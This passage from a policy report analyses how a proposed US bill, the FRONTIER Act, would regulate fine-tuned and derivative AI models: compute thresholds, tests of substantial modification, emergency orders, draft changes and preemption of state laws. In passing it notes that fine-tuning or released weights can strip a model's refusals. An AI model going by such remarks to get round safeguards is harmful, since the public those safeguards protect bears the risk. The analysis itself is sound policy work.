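Unlike the EU's one-third test, which compares two amounts of compute, a test based on measured risk would compare the original model with the modified one. An evaluator would run the same tests of dangerous capabilities on both, and the modification would count as substantial if it increased those capabilities by more than a set margin.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows how the two approaches could lead to different results. Under a risk test, the cybersecurity version would probably not count as a substantial modification, however much compute the fine-tuning took, because its scores barely changed. The biology version probably would count, however little compute was used, because it answered questions about biological threats that the model had previously refused.

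Comparing capabilities would still miss some important changes. Publishing a model's weights uses no training compute and doesn't change its test scores, but it lets anyone remove its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act covers this change because its test is whether a new way of deploying the model calls for a risk assessment. A developer would not first have to show that the risk had risen.

The bill also treats existing information differently from OpenAI and Thinking Machines, which compared their models with open models that people could already download. It excludes risks from information only if that information is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could not rely on the exclusion merely because a rival's model gave the same answer. The developer might still argue that help from a free model is "publicly available" under the main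 definition.

### The same specialist from two developers

Suppose the original developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP fine-tunes it for virology with another 5 × 10^23. The total is still above 10^26, so the result is a frontier model if it remains general enough. The developer would probably have to publish a report when it deployed the model, either because the model was new or because the virology training called for a risk assessment.

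A large developer's framework would have to cover this model, and the report would have to describe the developer's risk assessments and their results. If the developer was very large, the Under Secretary could also order an extra outside assessment after a substantial modification.

A smaller frontier developer would have to publish the report but wouldn't need a framework, so it might have no assessment to describe. Such a company could still make a very capable model. At the chip price Heim and Koessler assumed, training this base model would cost about $350 million, well below the $1 billion in spending at which a developer counts as large.

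An unrelated firm that downloads the base model and does the same fine-tuning probably has no duties, as under the state laws, because its own compute is far below the threshold. If a court also counted the compute used to train the base model, the firm would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. It would have to assess catastrophic risk only if it also met the revenue and spending thresholds for a large developer.

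The original developer would probably not have to report on the firm's version, because the firm deployed it. But it would have had duties when it released the weights, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. As under California's law, a large developer's assessment should then consider hostile fine-tuning. Offering a new fine-tuning service could trigger the same duties. California's law leaves both cases unclear because it doesn't define a substantial modification.

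The bill is narrower than California's law in that the modified model must itself be a frontier model. A specialized edition too narrow to be a foundation model would therefore need no report. California's wording may cover such an edition if the original developer makes it.

### Emergency orders and derivatives

The Act's strongest provision on derivatives is separate from its test of substantial modification. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order suspending or restricting a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order specified otherwise, it would also apply to any version made by changing the model's weights, however little compute the change took. The order would extend to later models trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, so it could cover distilled models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

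Enforcing an order against outsiders would be difficult. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. A firm that had independently downloaded the weights would probably not be acting in concert with the developer. The rule on distillation would also not cover a student model trained before the order.

### How the June draft differed

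The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defined a substantial modification in the same words, but other definitions that affect derivatives changed between June and July:

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
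|---|---|---|
| Later compute that counts | Changes that "the developer of such model applies to such model" | Changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" |
| Minimum revenue for a frontier developer | Over $50 million in the previous year | None |
| Catastrophic risk from helping people make cyber weapons | Not included | Included |
| Failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures | A critical safety incident | Not listed |

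The June wording on compute assumed that the same company trained and modified the model. The July wording, like California's law, leaves unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. This uncertainty matters more now that the revenue minimum is gone, because a court that counted that compute could impose duties on even the smallest fine-tuner.

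The change on cyber weapons matters to security specialists because the June draft covered attacks that a model carried out without meaningful human oversight, but not a model that helped a person build an attack tool. The last change weakens the bill. Under the June wording, a developer might have had to report that outsiders had fine-tuned away its model's refusals, because that is arguably a failure of risk mitigation.

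### Who evaluates the risk

Supporters argue that a flexible standard can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one testing method into law. This argument applies well to specialized models, because virology and cybersecurity require different tests, and both sets of tests will need frequent revision.

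In practice, the developer would first decide whether a modification is substantial. A large developer's framework would have to describe how it makes that decision, and an auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed the framework. The Under Secretary's criteria would limit the developer's discretion, but only very large developers would need a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

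Fathom describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes". They could lose their licences for poor work, but the bill would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

Another objection is that a developer can calculate compute before training but can measure a model's risk only afterwards. This is a modest problem for the original developer, which could test the finished specialist model before releasing it. It would be a much bigger problem for a small firm if a future law used measured risk to decide whether outside modifiers had any duties, because the firm might have to pay for expert tests just to learn whether the law applied. O'Brien and colleagues' biological test questions and documents, for instance, cost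 over $200,000 to create.

The Under Secretary could reduce this uncertainty by listing changes that always require an assessment, such as removing refusals or training on data about dangerous pathogens. Developers could then check the list before modifying a model.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The bill also requires the thresholds to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to account for more efficient algorithms. These instructions conflict because, if better algorithms let a company match a 10^26 FLOP model using 10^25 FLOP, the compute threshold would need to fall to keep covering that capability.

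The restriction prevents a regulator from extending the law to thousands of small firms without a vote in Congress. But it also rules out a lower threshold for biological models, such as the threshold in President Biden's executive order. No definition of a substantial modification that the Under Secretary wrote would apply to gpt-oss-120b, Evo 2 or DeepSeek's distilled models, because none of them was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

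### What would happen to state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would displace laws already in force, but the sponsors clearly intend it to displace all three of these.

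Few specialized models would lose protection immediately, because those laws also start at 10^26 operations. Original developers would face a clearer duty to report when they released weights or opened a fine-tuning service. California's whistleblower rules, which also cover risks from smaller foundation models, would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

The ban might do more harm by blocking future state laws. It protects developers of any "AI model", while the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. A state that required makers of small virology models to report their risks could therefore face a challenge, even though no federal rule covered those models. The state could reasonably reply that rules for smaller models fall largely outside the ban, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models.

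States could also try a duty that does not fit neatly into any of the three areas, such as a requirement to take reasonable care or a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. New York's dropped distillation clause might therefore survive if a state attached it to such a ban, but not if the state attached it to transparency reports. General criminal law would still apply.

The June draft would have overridden state laws on model development more broadly, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing that override. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, attributes the three-year limit to the July bill, but the text of that bill has no time limit.

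### Progress in Congress

Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. Press coverage up to 2 December mentions neither a hearing nor a vote.

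On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not yet released the full text. Under the revision, a state could have a much stronger case for regulating specialized models below 10^26 FLOP. But someone would have to decide whether a law that covered more models but required less of each counted as "more protective".

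The revision would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The power to order corrections would address Fathom's main criticism.

If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican president faces a Democratic Congress.
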